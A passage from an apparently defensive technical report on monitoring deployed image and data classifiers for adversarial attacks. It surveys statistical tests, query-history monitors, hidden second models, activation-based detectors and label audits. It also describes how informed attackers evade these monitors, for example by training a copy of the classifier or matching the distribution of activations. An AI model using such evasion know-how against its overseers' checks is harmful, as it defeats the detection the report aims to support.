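Many different inputs lead to the same predicted class, so an attacker can change the inputs without changing the class counts. But the attacker can't make the altered stream match the ordinary one exactly. Suppose the true class is always clear from the image itself. The classifier's accuracy then depends only on which images arrive and how often. If the attacked stream had the same distribution of images as the normal stream, the classifier would be right just as often as before. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, argue along similar lines that adversarial examples must differ statistically from the training data, since the classifier would otherwise label them correctly. (The argument doesn't cover cases like Solozobov's loans, where two identical applications can have different outcomes.)

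With enough data, a suitable test of the inputs will therefore detect any such attack, even a perfectly balanced one.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

The usual way to compare two batches of complex inputs is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It relies on a kernel, a function k(x, y) that scores how similar two inputs are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, which equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The squared MMD is

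MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

where x and x′ are different inputs from the reference batch, and y and y′ are different inputs from the current one. If the average similarity is 0.60 within each batch but only 0.55 between them, MMD² is 0.10. With a Gaussian kernel and unlimited data, it is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

To set a threshold, the operator can pool the two batches, split the pool at random many times and recalculate MMD² for each split. Raising an alarm only when the original MMD² exceeds 95% of these values gives a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

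Grosse and colleagues tested MMD on MNIST's handwritten digits, the DREBIN collection of Android apps, and serum samples from breast-cancer patients and healthy people. They drew batches containing only adversarial examples and repeated each test 200 times. The table shows the smallest batch size they tried at which all 200 tests detected the attack.

| Attack | MNIST | DREBIN | Serum samples |
|---|---|---|---|
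| Fast gradient sign (changes every feature) | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Saliency map (changes a few features) | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| Attack on a support vector machine | 10 | 10 | not tested |
| Attack on a decision tree | not detected with 500 | 50 | 50 |

Some of these results make the test look more useful than it is. DREBIN's features are yes-or-no values, but two of the attacks gave them fractional values, which an operator could spot without any statistics.

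The one failure came from an attack that changed about one pixel per digit. In sets of 1,000 images, the average MMD was 0.100 for the altered digits and 0.105 for ordinary test digits. Two harmless edits, mirroring the digits and subsampling their pixels, raised the MMD to 0.306 and 2.159, while the highest value for any attack was 0.603. The size of the MMD therefore can't prove an attack or rule one out. Because the test compares whole batches, it also can't identify which inputs someone altered, as Grosse and colleagues point out.

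Testing each predicted class separately should help against a balanced attack. If an attack makes a classifier label ones as twos and twos as threes, the full batch still contains the usual mix of digits, but the images labelled "two" now look like ones. Grosse and colleagues tried separate tests for each class, and the batch size needed to detect the fast gradient sign attack on DREBIN fell from 50 to 10. They report that grouping by predicted class worked better than grouping by true class, but their table shows the opposite wherever the two differ, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

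### Small alterations and diluted batches

In high-dimensional data, the natural differences between inputs can be much larger than the changes an attack makes. Suppose each of the 3,072 numbers in a 32 by 32 colour image lies between 0 and 1 and has a standard deviation of 0.25 across images. The squared distance between two unrelated images then averages 3,072 × 2 × 0.25² = 384. An attack that shifts every number by 8/255 adds only about 3, less than 1%, so a kernel based on distance hardly changes.

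The operator can instead compare more compact descriptions of the inputs. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) notes that the results of two-sample tests can depend on how the samples are represented. Zhou and colleagues applied MMD to activations from the classifier's second-to-last layer. They also developed USAD, a test that measures how widely these activations spread and how much they vary when the operator adds random noise to each input.

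*One Stone, Two Birds* (2025), which builds a defence on MMD, describes the measure as effective with small batches. However, when an attack had altered every CIFAR-10 image, Zhou and colleagues' MMD test detected 83% of batches of 50 but only 29% of batches of 10. The next table shows their results for batches of 50 that mixed altered and ordinary images.

| Share of images altered | MMD alarms | USAD alarms |
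|---|---|---|
| 100% | 83% | 100% |
| 80% | 62% | 100% |
| 60% | 34% | 100% |
| 40% | 20% | 90% |
| 20% | 5% | 35% |
| None | 4% | 4% |

In another experiment, with larger alterations to 10% of the images, USAD detected 65% of batches of 50, 84% of batches of 100 and 96% of batches of 1,000. The MMD test's detection rate stayed close to its false-alarm rate at every batch size. When only 1% of images were altered, USAD had almost no power either. Zhou and colleagues calculate that detecting an attack that alters half as large a share of inputs requires about four times as many inputs, the same inverse-square rule that applies to class counts. The small size of their reference set, 100 images, also limited how much a larger current batch could help.

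Balancing the predicted classes doesn't directly help an attacker evade a test of raw inputs, because an altered image of a cat still looks like a cat whichever class the classifier predicts. It may help a little against a test of activations, since these partly reflect the predicted class. Zhou and colleagues didn't balance their attacks, so balanced attacks may be slightly harder to detect than their results suggest.

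An adaptive attacker has to keep the whole batch close to normal on whatever the test measures. When Zhou and colleagues designed an attack to do this, USAD's power fell from 100% to 82% with batches of 10 images but was nearly 100% with batches of 20. A different adaptive attack also kept its alterations as small as possible, and USAD caught only 45% of its 50-image batches, even though every image was altered.

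Harmless changes caused fewer false alarms than the mirrored digits might suggest. Zhou and colleagues ran USAD's two component tests on CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of similar photographs. The tests raised alarms on 8% and 10% of batches, instead of the intended 5%. Raising the thresholds cut the false alarm rate to 1%, and both tests still detected over 99% of batches in which every image was altered. Higher thresholds would reduce detection more for an attack on a small part of the stream.

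### Attackers who are still searching

An attacker who can't see inside a classifier often has to find each alteration by trial and error, submitting almost the same image again and again. A query-history monitor stores recent inputs, usually as compact fingerprints, and raises an alarm when a new input is too similar to an earlier one.

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, tested this idea with two attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers, one using the classifier's internal calculations and the other using only its outputs. Without a monitor, both attacks succeeded in all 100 trials, after an average of 7 to 72 queries. A monitor that stored the last 50 queries caught the attacker in 51 to 94 of the 100 trials, depending on the attack, the classifier and the similarity measure. The attacks that got through usually succeeded within their first few rounds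 of queries, when the monitor had stored few of them.

On a shared service receiving 1,000 inputs an hour, other people's queries would push an attacker's out of a 50-query memory within three minutes. Eykholt and colleagues found that attackers nearly always succeeded once their earlier queries had dropped out of the memory. Keeping a separate history for each user stops other people's queries from displacing the attacker's, but an attacker can open several accounts, so the monitor also needs to compare queries across users.

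Such comparisons could cause false alarms if different users submit similar inputs. Eykholt and colleagues found no false matches among 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, 4,890 voice commands and 117,577 photographs of landmarks. However, *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) included stills from fixed cameras, which naturally resemble one another. In that study, Blacklight, a method Eykholt and colleagues had also used, had average false-positive rates of 31% and 42% on streams built around two image collections.

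To reduce these false alarms, Lee and colleagues also looked at how the soft outputs changed over time. As an attacker searches, the probability of the original class tends to follow a trend, because each query builds on the results of earlier ones. They expected no such trend in harmless stills. Checking for a trend cut the false-positive rates to 0% and 6%, and the monitor still detected nearly all the attack queries. Harmless camera footage could also show a trend, for example as a truck slowly approaches, so an operator would need to test the method on local footage.

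Keeping the predicted classes balanced probably makes an attacker easier to catch if they have to search for attacks by querying the deployed classifier. The balanced speech-command attacks relied on knowing which classes each recording could be altered to produce. Learning this from the deployed classifier would take more queries than finding any one wrong class.

A query history doesn't help if the attacker develops the attack elsewhere. Eykholt and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could send only ordinary queries, use the answers to train a copy of the classifier and prepare the attack on the copy. They cite a case in which security researchers copied Proofpoint's email filter, which attached its scores to message headers. Attacks prepared on a copy often work on the original too, so the attacker can send each finished input once, leaving no near-duplicates for the monitor to find.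 Lee and colleagues note that this approach requires training data similar to the original's and can take a lot of computing power.

### Checking a prediction against a mirror image

A photograph of a cat still shows a cat when mirrored, so a reliable classifier should give similar soft outputs for both versions. Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich (2019), in *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations*, used this expectation to check images one at a time. They ran the classifier on each image and a transformed copy, then measured the difference between the two soft outputs with the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

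Suppose a classifier with two classes gives an image a 0.97 probability of being a truck. If it gives the mirror image a probability of 0.95, the divergence between the two predictions is about 0.005. If it gives the mirror image only 0.30, the divergence is about 1.04, which suggests that the first prediction was unreliable.

Mirroring images separated adversarial ones from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.98 on three classifiers. A slight zoom worked about as well, and a change in brightness worked slightly worse. When Bahat and colleagues set the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary images, only 2% of attacks got past the mirror check if the attacker didn't know about it.

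Class balance doesn't affect this check, because it compares each image only with its own copy. To evade it, an attacker who knows about the check has to make the classifier give similar wrong answers for both versions. In the first round of tests, such attackers succeeded 93% to 100% of the time, with alterations that people still couldn't see. Bahat and colleagues then changed the calculation to focus on the most likely classes, which cut the evasion rate to between 53% and 84%. Successful attacks on the mirror check then needed about ten times as much distortion as attacks that ignored it, enough for a person to notice.

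Those results are for targeted attacks. Untargeted attacks, which can produce any wrong class, needed much less distortion. A balanced attack is closer to a targeted one because the attacker has to control which classes gain predictions. But swapping similar classes, such as two breeds of dog, may be easier than reaching a class chosen at random.

PFD, a newer detector, also judges images individually by how they respond to small changes. When Zhou and colleagues tested it against an attack designed to evade it, it caught none of the attack's images. Detectors of individual inputs are also limited more generally, because reliably recognising adversarial examples is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly.

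### A hidden second model

An operator can also check predictions with a second model that outsiders never see. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) introduced the Predict-Detect design, in which the operator divides the input features into two sets and trains a classifier on each. One classifier answers users while the other stays hidden, and the monitor tracks how often the two disagree. Because the public classifier doesn't use the hidden classifier's features, attackers can't learn how much those features matter by testing it, however often they try.

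Sethi and Kantardzic simulated attacks on four streams of data, including phishing websites and mouse movements used to tell people from bots. The attacks avoided inputs that the public classifier was likely to be uncertain about. A monitor that counted uncertain predictions missed the attack in all four streams, while Predict-Detect caught every one. When the researchers ran five successive attacks on each stream, the uncertainty monitor raised only four alarms for 20 attacks, and Predict-Detect caught them all. It needed labels for no more than 7% of inputs, to confirm its alarms and retrain the classifiers.

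The predicted classes were far from balanced during these attacks. Half of each stream was malicious, and the reported averages imply that accuracy fell to roughly 50% during an attack, so the public classifier must have accepted almost all the malicious inputs. Counting the predicted classes would have exposed the attacks within about a dozen predictions. The experiments show that the hidden classifier works where an uncertainty monitor fails, but they don't test it against an attack that class counts would miss.

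In theory, comparing the public classifier's predictions with those of a hidden classifier should work well against a balanced attack. Suppose the two classifiers normally disagree on 5% of inputs, and an attack changes the public classifier's predictions on 10% of inputs. If the hidden classifier disagrees with 95% of the changed predictions, the overall disagreement rate rises from 5% to 14%, which takes only about 60 predictions to detect. To avoid detection, the attacker has to make the hidden classifier give the same wrong answers without seeing its outputs.

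The design works only if each set of features is enough to classify inputs accurately. Sethi and Kantardzic give the example of an identity check that uses both a face and a fingerprint, where an attacker who fools one part learns nothing about the other. Photographs are harder to divide, because neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information. An alteration spread across the whole image also reaches the hidden classifier and may fool both classifiers in the same way.

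## Does watching internal activations expose a balanced attack?

A balanced attack can cause a mismatch between a classifier's internal activations and its predictions. If the attack makes the classifier label a cat as a truck, the activations in the early and middle layers may still look like those of a cat. A monitor that compares activations with predictions can detect this mismatch. It works well against attackers who don't try to evade it, but those who know about it can often make the activations fit the wrong class too.

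### A second class estimate from an early layer

Suppose the operator trains a simple classifier on the activations of an early layer. Each input then has an early estimate of its class as well as a final prediction, and on clean inputs the two agree 97% of the time. An attacker changes the predictions for 10% of inputs and keeps the class counts balanced, but barely changes the early activations. For the attacked inputs, the early estimate still usually gives the original class. It matches the new prediction only about 0.3% of the time, when it happens to make the same mistake. Overall agreement falls to

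0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 0.3% ≈ 87.3%

Over 1,000 inputs, the number of agreements drops from 970 to 873. The standard deviation on clean inputs is √(1,000 × 0.97 × 0.03) ≈ 5.4, so the drop is about 18 standard deviations. A one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power needs about 35 inputs to detect the attack, or about 2,100 if the attacker alters 1% of the stream.

The monitor has to record each early estimate together with the prediction for the same input, because the attack changes only how often each estimate occurs with each prediction (their joint distribution). If the classes are equally common, each still receives about 10% of the early estimates, because the attack barely changes the early activations. Each also receives 10% of the predictions, because the attack is balanced. Separate counts of estimates and predictions would therefore look normal.

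This resembles checking predictions against a hidden second classifier, but the operator doesn't have to split the input features into two sets. However, the early estimate and the prediction depend on the same early layers, so a single change can affect both.

### Why the signal fades in later layers

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, followed attacked CIFAR-10 photographs through a network layer by layer. At each layer, they averaged the activations of each class's training images to find that class's centre, then measured how close each attacked image was to every centre. Over successive layers, the attacked images moved gradually away from the centre of their original class and towards that of the wrong one. The network's final output classified only 4.9% of them correctly. When the researchers instead classified suspicious-looking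 images by a vote across three middle layers, accuracy on attacked images rose to 44.2%.

An attacked input's activations in the last layers have to resemble those of the wrong class, because the network computes its prediction from them. Activations in the first layers don't have to, but they separate the classes less well. The next table shows how both problems weaken the signal in the ten-class example. It assumes that an attacked input's activations at the monitored layer resemble those of either the original class or the wrong one.

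| Agreement on clean inputs | Attacked inputs that still look like the original class | Agreement with 10% attacked | Drop over 1,000 inputs (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | All | 87.3% | 17.9 |
| 97% | Half | 92.2% | 9.0 |
| 97% | One in ten | 96.0% | 1.8 |
| 60% | All | 54.4% | 3.6 |

Sun and colleagues also built a detector that flags an image if its activations across several layers aren't close enough to any class. It caught 80.3% of attacked images on one network. However, they set the threshold using the attacked images, which an operator couldn't do before an attack. The full system's accuracy on clean images was also about nine percentage points lower than the network's own, partly because it sent some of them to the less accurate middle layers.

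### Comparing activations with the classifier's own probabilities

Miller, Wang and Kesidis (2017) developed a detector called Anomaly Detection of Attacks (ADA) in *When Not to Classify*. They reasoned that an attacked image should look too unusual for its predicted class and too typical of some other class, presumably the original one.

To prepare the detector, they fit a probability distribution to each class's activations at a chosen layer. Write g(z|c) for how likely the activations z are under the distribution for class c. For a new image that the network assigns to class j, ADA finds the other class, i, for which g(z|i) is highest. It then calculates the probability of class j in two ways, considering only these two classes:

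Pⱼ = g(z|j) / (g(z|j) + g(z|i))

Qⱼ = fⱼ / (fⱼ + fᵢ)

The first comes from the activations and the second from the network's soft outputs, f. In each case, class i has the remaining probability. ADA compares the two results using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D = Pⱼ ln(Pⱼ / Qⱼ) + Pᵢ ln(Pᵢ / Qᵢ)

Suppose the network gives "truck" a probability of 0.97 and "cat" 0.03. If the activations give "truck" 0.95 and "cat" 0.05, D is about 0.006. If they give "truck" 0.20 and "cat" 0.80, D is about 2.3, and the detector raises an alarm.

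Miller and colleagues tested ADA on MNIST's digits and CIFAR-10's photographs. For each image, they chose one of the nine wrong classes uniformly at random and altered the image to make the classifier predict that class. The original classes were equally common, so the attacks should have kept the predicted class counts close to balanced. The next table shows how well several versions of ADA detected the fast gradient sign attack on CIFAR-10.

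| Version | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Earlier method: predicted class only, one layer | 0.827 |
| ADA: two classes, one layer | 0.829 |
| ADA: largest D from three layers | 0.876 |
| The same, with more weight on unusual confusions | 0.924 |
| The same, with activations modelled in pairs | 0.927 |

The fourth version gives more weight to pairs of classes that the network rarely confuses, since a cat labelled as a truck is more suspicious than a cat labelled as a dog. Looking at a second class barely helped in this test. It helped a lot when the researchers added harmless noise to some ordinary MNIST digits, because noise can make a digit look unusual for its own class without making it look typical of another. The earlier method's AUROC fell from 0.975 to 0.783, while the simplest version of ADA fell only from 0.970 to 0.920.

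The best version also caught 81% of images altered by the Carlini-Wagner attack, which makes very small changes, with a false-alarm rate of 12%. At 1,000 ordinary images an hour, that would be 120 false alarms an hour. An operator could instead track the overall alarm rate. If the attack altered 10% of images, that rate would rise from 12% to 18.9%, and the operator could detect the increase after about 160 images.

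Across the three attacks tested on CIFAR-10, the largest value came from the earliest of the three layers in 37% of detections, the middle layer in 40%, and the layer just before the output in 23%. The lower share for that last layer fits the idea that the signal fades toward the output.

### Combining tests across layers

Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021), in *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*, combined tests from many layers into a single score. Their method, JTLA, needs a set of clean, labelled inputs for reference and works in four steps:

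1. **Find neighbours.** At each layer, JTLA finds the k reference inputs whose activations are most similar to those of the new input, and counts how many belong to each class.
2. **Measure how unusual the counts are.** It compares them with the usual counts for inputs with the same predicted class, using T = Σ kᵢ ln(kᵢ / (kπᵢ)). Here kᵢ is the number of neighbours from class i and πᵢ is that class's usual share.
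3. **Combine the layers.** It turns each T into a p-value, the share of clean inputs with a value at least as high, and multiplies the p-values from all the layers.
4. **Consider other classes.** It repeats the calculation as if each of the other classes were the true one, then compares the best of these results with the result for the predicted class.

Suppose an input that the network labels "truck" usually has 16 trucks, three cars and one cat among its 20 nearest neighbours at some layer. T is zero for a new "truck" whose neighbours have exactly this mix, and about 31 for one whose neighbours are four trucks, two cars and 14 cats.

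The final score is

S = ln(q_other / q_pred)

where q_pred is the combined p-value for the predicted class and q_other is the highest one for any other class. If the values are 0.001 for "truck" and 0.3 for "cat", S is ln(300) ≈ 5.7, which strongly suggests that someone has altered a picture of a cat.

Multiplying p-values treats the layers as independent, which they aren't. Even so, this simple method usually did better than two alternatives that don't require independence.

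Raghuram and colleagues tested JTLA on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. The next table shows what the earlier layers added, measured by average precision. This is the share of alarms that were real attacks, averaged over a range of thresholds. The projected gradient descent attack changed each pixel by at most 1/255 of the full range.

| Layers used | SVHN, projected gradient descent | SVHN, Carlini-Wagner | CIFAR-10, projected gradient descent | CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner |
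|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 0.635 | 0.914 | 0.740 | 0.966 |
| Last three | 0.685 | 0.939 | 0.747 | 0.966 |
| All | 0.738 | 0.963 | 0.771 | 0.966 |

Using every layer helped in three of the four cases. The exception may arise because the Carlini-Wagner attack works directly on the last layer's scores. Considering other possible classes (step 4) improved the results in every comparison, though usually by only a few hundredths.

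The researchers also designed an attack to make an altered image's neighbours come from the wrong class at every layer. JTLA still did better than most of the five other detectors they tested, but on MNIST the version the attack targeted became much less accurate as the alterations grew.

Both ADA and JTLA use activations from one particular network, so an operator who replaces the classifier must refit the detector. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) presents a way to adapt an existing detector to a new network. Overall, this worked better than training a new detector, although training a new one remained competitive when labelled data were very scarce.

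### Recent tests against informed attackers

In the most demanding tests, the attacker knows everything about both the classifier and the detector. Rojas (2025) ran such a test on two widely used activation-based detectors in a master's thesis, *Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection*. One, the Mahalanobis detector, measures how far an input's activations are from the centre of a class, allowing for how much that class normally varies. The other, local intrinsic dimensionality, examines how the distances to an input's nearest neighbours grow from one neighbour to the next.

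Both detectors did well on MNIST when the attacker ignored them, and the Mahalanobis detector was the best of those tested on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The informed attacker also failed on MNIST. But on SVHN, the attack almost always fooled the classifier and evaded either detector, even though each was set to flag 10% of ordinary images. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it had a very high success rate against every detector tested. Rojas's own detector trains small networks to imitate the classifier's activations on ordinary images and flags any image on which the imitation is poor. It limited the attack to about 20% success on SVHN but failed on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

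Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, came closer to testing a balanced attack. They trained a second network, the verifier, to check the classifier's predictions, then attacked both together. For each test they kept 1,000 successful attacks, 100 for each wrong class. The classes in CIFAR-10 are equally common, so class counts couldn't have revealed these attacks. The table shows how many the verifier caught.

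| Images | Ordinary images flagged | Attacks caught, type used in training | Attacks caught, unfamiliar type |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.6% | 42.8% | 4.4% |
| SVHN | 5.1% | 43.1% | 5.5% |
| STL-10 | 5.3% | 48.7% | 62.4% |

The third column is for projected gradient descent, which limits the change to each pixel. Two other attacks with the same limit gave similar results, although the verifier wasn't trained on them. The unfamiliar attack in the last column instead limits the total change across the image. On CIFAR-10, the verifier flagged a smaller share of these attacked images than of ordinary ones.

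Against attacks that limited the change to each pixel, the verifier still did much better than a simplified Mahalanobis detector and another activation-based detector. Each of those two detectors faced an attack aimed at its own score. The verifier uses activations only during training, to help generate difficult examples. Most of the improvement came from training against attacks on the verifier, and the activation patterns mainly helped its accuracy on clean images.

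These results are consistent with a more general finding in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors* (Kaya, Zafar and colleagues, 2022) that attacks designed to match the natural distribution of activations can evade both detectors that examine whole batches and those that judge individual inputs. As with class counts and confidence, a monitor cannot detect an attack on independent inputs if the attack preserves the joint distribution of everything the monitor records.

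### What a robust detector would imply

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that anyone with a robust detector could build a robust classifier. The detector in the proof either labels an input or rejects it. It is robust on a clean image x if it labels x correctly and, for every altered version within a distance ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects it. Rejecting the clean image counts as a failure, so a detector can't succeed by rejecting everything.

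Now suppose an attacker alters x by at most ε/2, producing x̂. The new classifier works as follows:

1. It runs the detector on x̂ and uses the label if the detector gives one.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and uses that image's label.

The search always succeeds, because the original image x is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. The search may find a different image, but that image is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x. The detector is robust at that distance, so the label must be correct. If the detector fails on a share β of inputs at distance ε, the new classifier fails on at most a share β at distance ε/2. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

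The new classifier would be far too slow to use, because it must search a vast number of possible images. But it needs no more training data than the detector, and Tramèr argues that a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. So there is reason to doubt a detector that implies a classifier far better than any known one.

Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than the best available at the time. They included ADA, JTLA and the Mahalanobis detector:

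| Detector | Images | Accuracy the detector implies at ε/2 | Best known classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADA | CIFAR-10 | at least 75% | 30% |
| JTLA | CIFAR-10 | at least 56% | 10% |
| JTLA | MNIST | at least 74% | 0% |
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 | at least 81% | 59% |

For JTLA on CIFAR-10, Tramèr subtracted a 5% classification error, a 20% false-alarm rate and a 19% miss rate from 100%, which leaves 56%. The MNIST result is especially implausible because the permitted alteration is larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest example of a different digit, so an attacker could turn one digit into another.

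ADA's 75% matches the result of its creators' own test, in which an attacker who knew about the detector fooled the whole system in at most about 25% of attempts. Tramèr's argument gives reason to think this attack was too weak to show the worst case. Rojas's later results for the Mahalanobis detector fit the same pattern.

Robust detectors may still be possible under the theorem. People can recognise slightly altered images, so robust classification is presumably possible, and a detector could be a breakthrough. The theorem also allows detectors to handle alterations twice as large as classifiers can. Results with mathematical guarantees fit this closely. One detector had a guaranteed accuracy of 37% on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, and a classifier had 39% for changes half that size.

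The theorem also concerns the worst possible attack, so a detector that fails Tramèr's check can still catch attackers who don't know about the detector. ADA's 81% detection rate for the Carlini-Wagner attack is valid for an attacker of this kind.

Finally, the theorem applies to detectors that judge inputs one at a time, but an operator watching a stream can also count alarms. The verifier missed 57% of the familiar attacks on CIFAR-10, but if such attacks made up 10% of the stream, its alarm rate would rise from 5.6% to 9.3%. A one-sided test would detect this increase after about 280 inputs. With the unfamiliar attack, the alarm rate would fall by about 0.1 percentage points, which is too little to detect in practice.

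## What do labelled samples and combined monitors add?

True labels expose a balanced attack because every mistake adds to the error count, even when the class counts stay the same. If a classifier labels a cat as a truck and a truck as a cat, the class counts don't change, but checking the two pictures reveals two mistakes. A few dozen randomly chosen labels can be enough to detect an attack on a tenth of the stream, while detecting an attack on a hundredth takes thousands. Weak alarms from other monitors can reduce the number of labels needed, as long as the operator knows how often those monitors raise false alarms.

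### How many labels an audit needs

Suppose a classifier is normally wrong on 5% of inputs. An attacker then forces wrong predictions on a random 10% of inputs and keeps the class counts balanced. The error rate rises to

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 100% = 14.5%

The operator labels n inputs chosen at random and counts the mistakes. For a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, the audit needs

n = ((1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.842 × √(0.145 × 0.855)) / (0.145 − 0.05))² ≈ 47

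This formula is slightly optimistic because mistakes come in whole numbers. Labelling 53 inputs and raising an alarm at six or more mistakes gives a false-alarm rate of 4.8% and a power of 80%.

| Inputs attacked | Error rate during the attack | Random labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.5% | 47 |
| 5% | 9.75% | 164 |
| 2% | 6.9% | 906 |
| 1% | 5.95% | 3,400 |
| 0.1% | 5.095% | 330,000 |

Balance makes no difference to any of these numbers.

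When an attack concerns a rare class, the operator can detect it with fewer labels by sampling only from the predictions of that class. In the earlier pneumonia example, a balanced attack made the classifier miss another 100 sick patients and flag another 100 healthy ones. The overall error rate rose from 1.45% to 3.45%, which takes about 310 random labels to detect. Among the 545 flagged patients, however, the share of mistakes rose from 17% to 36%, which takes only about 31 labels to detect. An attacker could avoid this check by leaving the healthy patients alone, but the number of flagged patients would then fall by more than four standard deviations, and the operator could detect the attack from the class counts.

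### Why the choice of labels must be random and secret

If the operator always labels the first 50 inputs of the day, an attacker can start with the 51st. Deciding at random whether to label each input after it arrives prevents this, but the operator should also hide the selections from the attacker. Suppose the operator labels 47 of every 10,000 inputs, or about one in 213. An attacker who can see the selections could stop as soon as the operator picks an altered input. By then the attacker would have altered about 213 inputs on average, and the audit would contain only one of them.

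Ben-Eliezer and Yogev studied this problem in general. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev (2019), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling*, constructed an extreme case in which an attacker sees each selection before sending the next number. The attacker can arrange for the sample to contain only the smallest numbers in the stream. They also proved that a large enough sample is representative whatever the attacker does. For a sample of fixed size k, it is enough that

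k ≥ 2 (ln R + ln(2/δ)) / ε²

Here R is the number of groups whose shares the sample must reproduce, ε is the largest acceptable error in any share, and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. With ten classes there are 20 groups, one for right and one for wrong predictions in each class. Keeping every share within five percentage points with 95% probability takes about 5,300 labels, whereas relying on secrecy takes far fewer.

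### Stretching a few labels with a second model

A second model can provisionally label the rest of the stream, and a few true labels can correct the resulting estimate of the classifier's error rate. Suppose the two models disagree on 8% of 10,000 unlabelled inputs. On 100 inputs with true labels, the classifier is wrong on 14 and the models disagree on 9. The provisional labels understate the error rate by about five percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 8% + 14% − 9% = 13%. If an attack fools both models in the same way, they may disagree no more than usual, but the true labels still reveal the mistakes.

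Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) built a monitor on this principle in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. It raises an alarm when a lower bound on the average error since monitoring began exceeds an upper bound on the normal error by more than a set tolerance. The false-alarm guarantee holds however often the operator checks and however poor the second model is, but it requires true labels for a random sample.

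One test gradually added noise to CIFAR-10 photographs and gave the monitor one true label and 15 unlabelled images per step. The error rate exceeded the tolerance at step 600. The monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, while a monitor that used only the true labels raised one at step 800 and a monitor without labels never raised one. In a test on a language model answering questions, the delay before the alarm fell from about 250 steps to 220. These improvements are modest, and none of the tests used adversarial attacks.

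Averaging the error rate since the start also slows detection of a late attack. After 900 labels at the normal 5% error rate, another 100 labels at 14.5% raise the average only to 5.95%. An operator should therefore run a fresh audit alongside the long-term average.

Operators can also need fewer labels by choosing the most informative inputs to check. In *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026) combine this selection with a second model's predictions and correct for the uneven selection so that the estimate stays unbiased.

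### Estimating accuracy with no labels

Other methods use no current labels. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) points out that they all need some assumption, and an attacker can try to find a case where the assumption doesn't help.

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model to predict where the classifier will make large errors, and raise an alarm when it flags more inputs than usual. In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) instead use the classifier's own uncertainty, which is one minus its maximum probability. Both methods limit false alarms as long as, roughly, correct predictions don't start to look like mistakes more often than before. Meeting that condition doesn't prevent missed attacks, because it still holds when an attacker causes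 confident mistakes, which raise no alarm.

*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) uses 12 measures, including the maximum probability and entropy, to estimate the chance that each prediction is correct. It then compares the average estimate with the average for a labelled test set. In experiments on satellite images, the method never approved a set of images on which accuracy had fallen by more than three percentage points. But its estimates have to remain accurate on the new data, which nobody can confirm without labels, so Pouget and colleagues recommend collecting a small labelled sample from time to time. They also state that they assume nobody is trying to deceive the method.

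Another approach gives more weight to labelled reference inputs that resemble the current ones. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that such methods commonly assume the same input still has the same label. That assumption holds for most adversarial examples, but the reference set contains no altered inputs to give more weight to.

Even without an attacker, label-free estimates can be too imprecise. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) reports that most of its estimated error rates were within 10 percentage points of the true rates. The 10% attack in the audit example raises the error rate by 9.5 points, which is within that margin.

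### Test inputs with known answers

An operator can also add inputs with known labels to the stream. These help when the attack affects everything that passes through the system. Suppose someone sticks a patterned film on a camera lens, and the film acts as a universal perturbation that changes 80% of predictions. If the operator places three objects with known labels in front of the camera, the chance that the classifier gets at least one wrong is 1 − 0.2³ ≈ 99%. Test images fed in after the camera wouldn't reveal the film, because they don't pass through the lens.

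Test inputs can also reveal a modified classifier. *VerIDeep* (2018) describes inputs that look ordinary but produce different outputs if someone has changed the model's parameters. In *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026) found that making such inputs more sensitive to tampering also makes them easier for a dishonest host to recognise and handle differently.

Test inputs don't help against an attacker who alters only their own inputs, because the classifier and sensor still work normally and the test inputs get the right answers. Ordinary test inputs also miss a backdoor unless they happen to contain its trigger. Inputs designed to be sensitive to changes in the model may reveal a backdoor added after the operator recorded the right answers.

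### Pooling weak alarms

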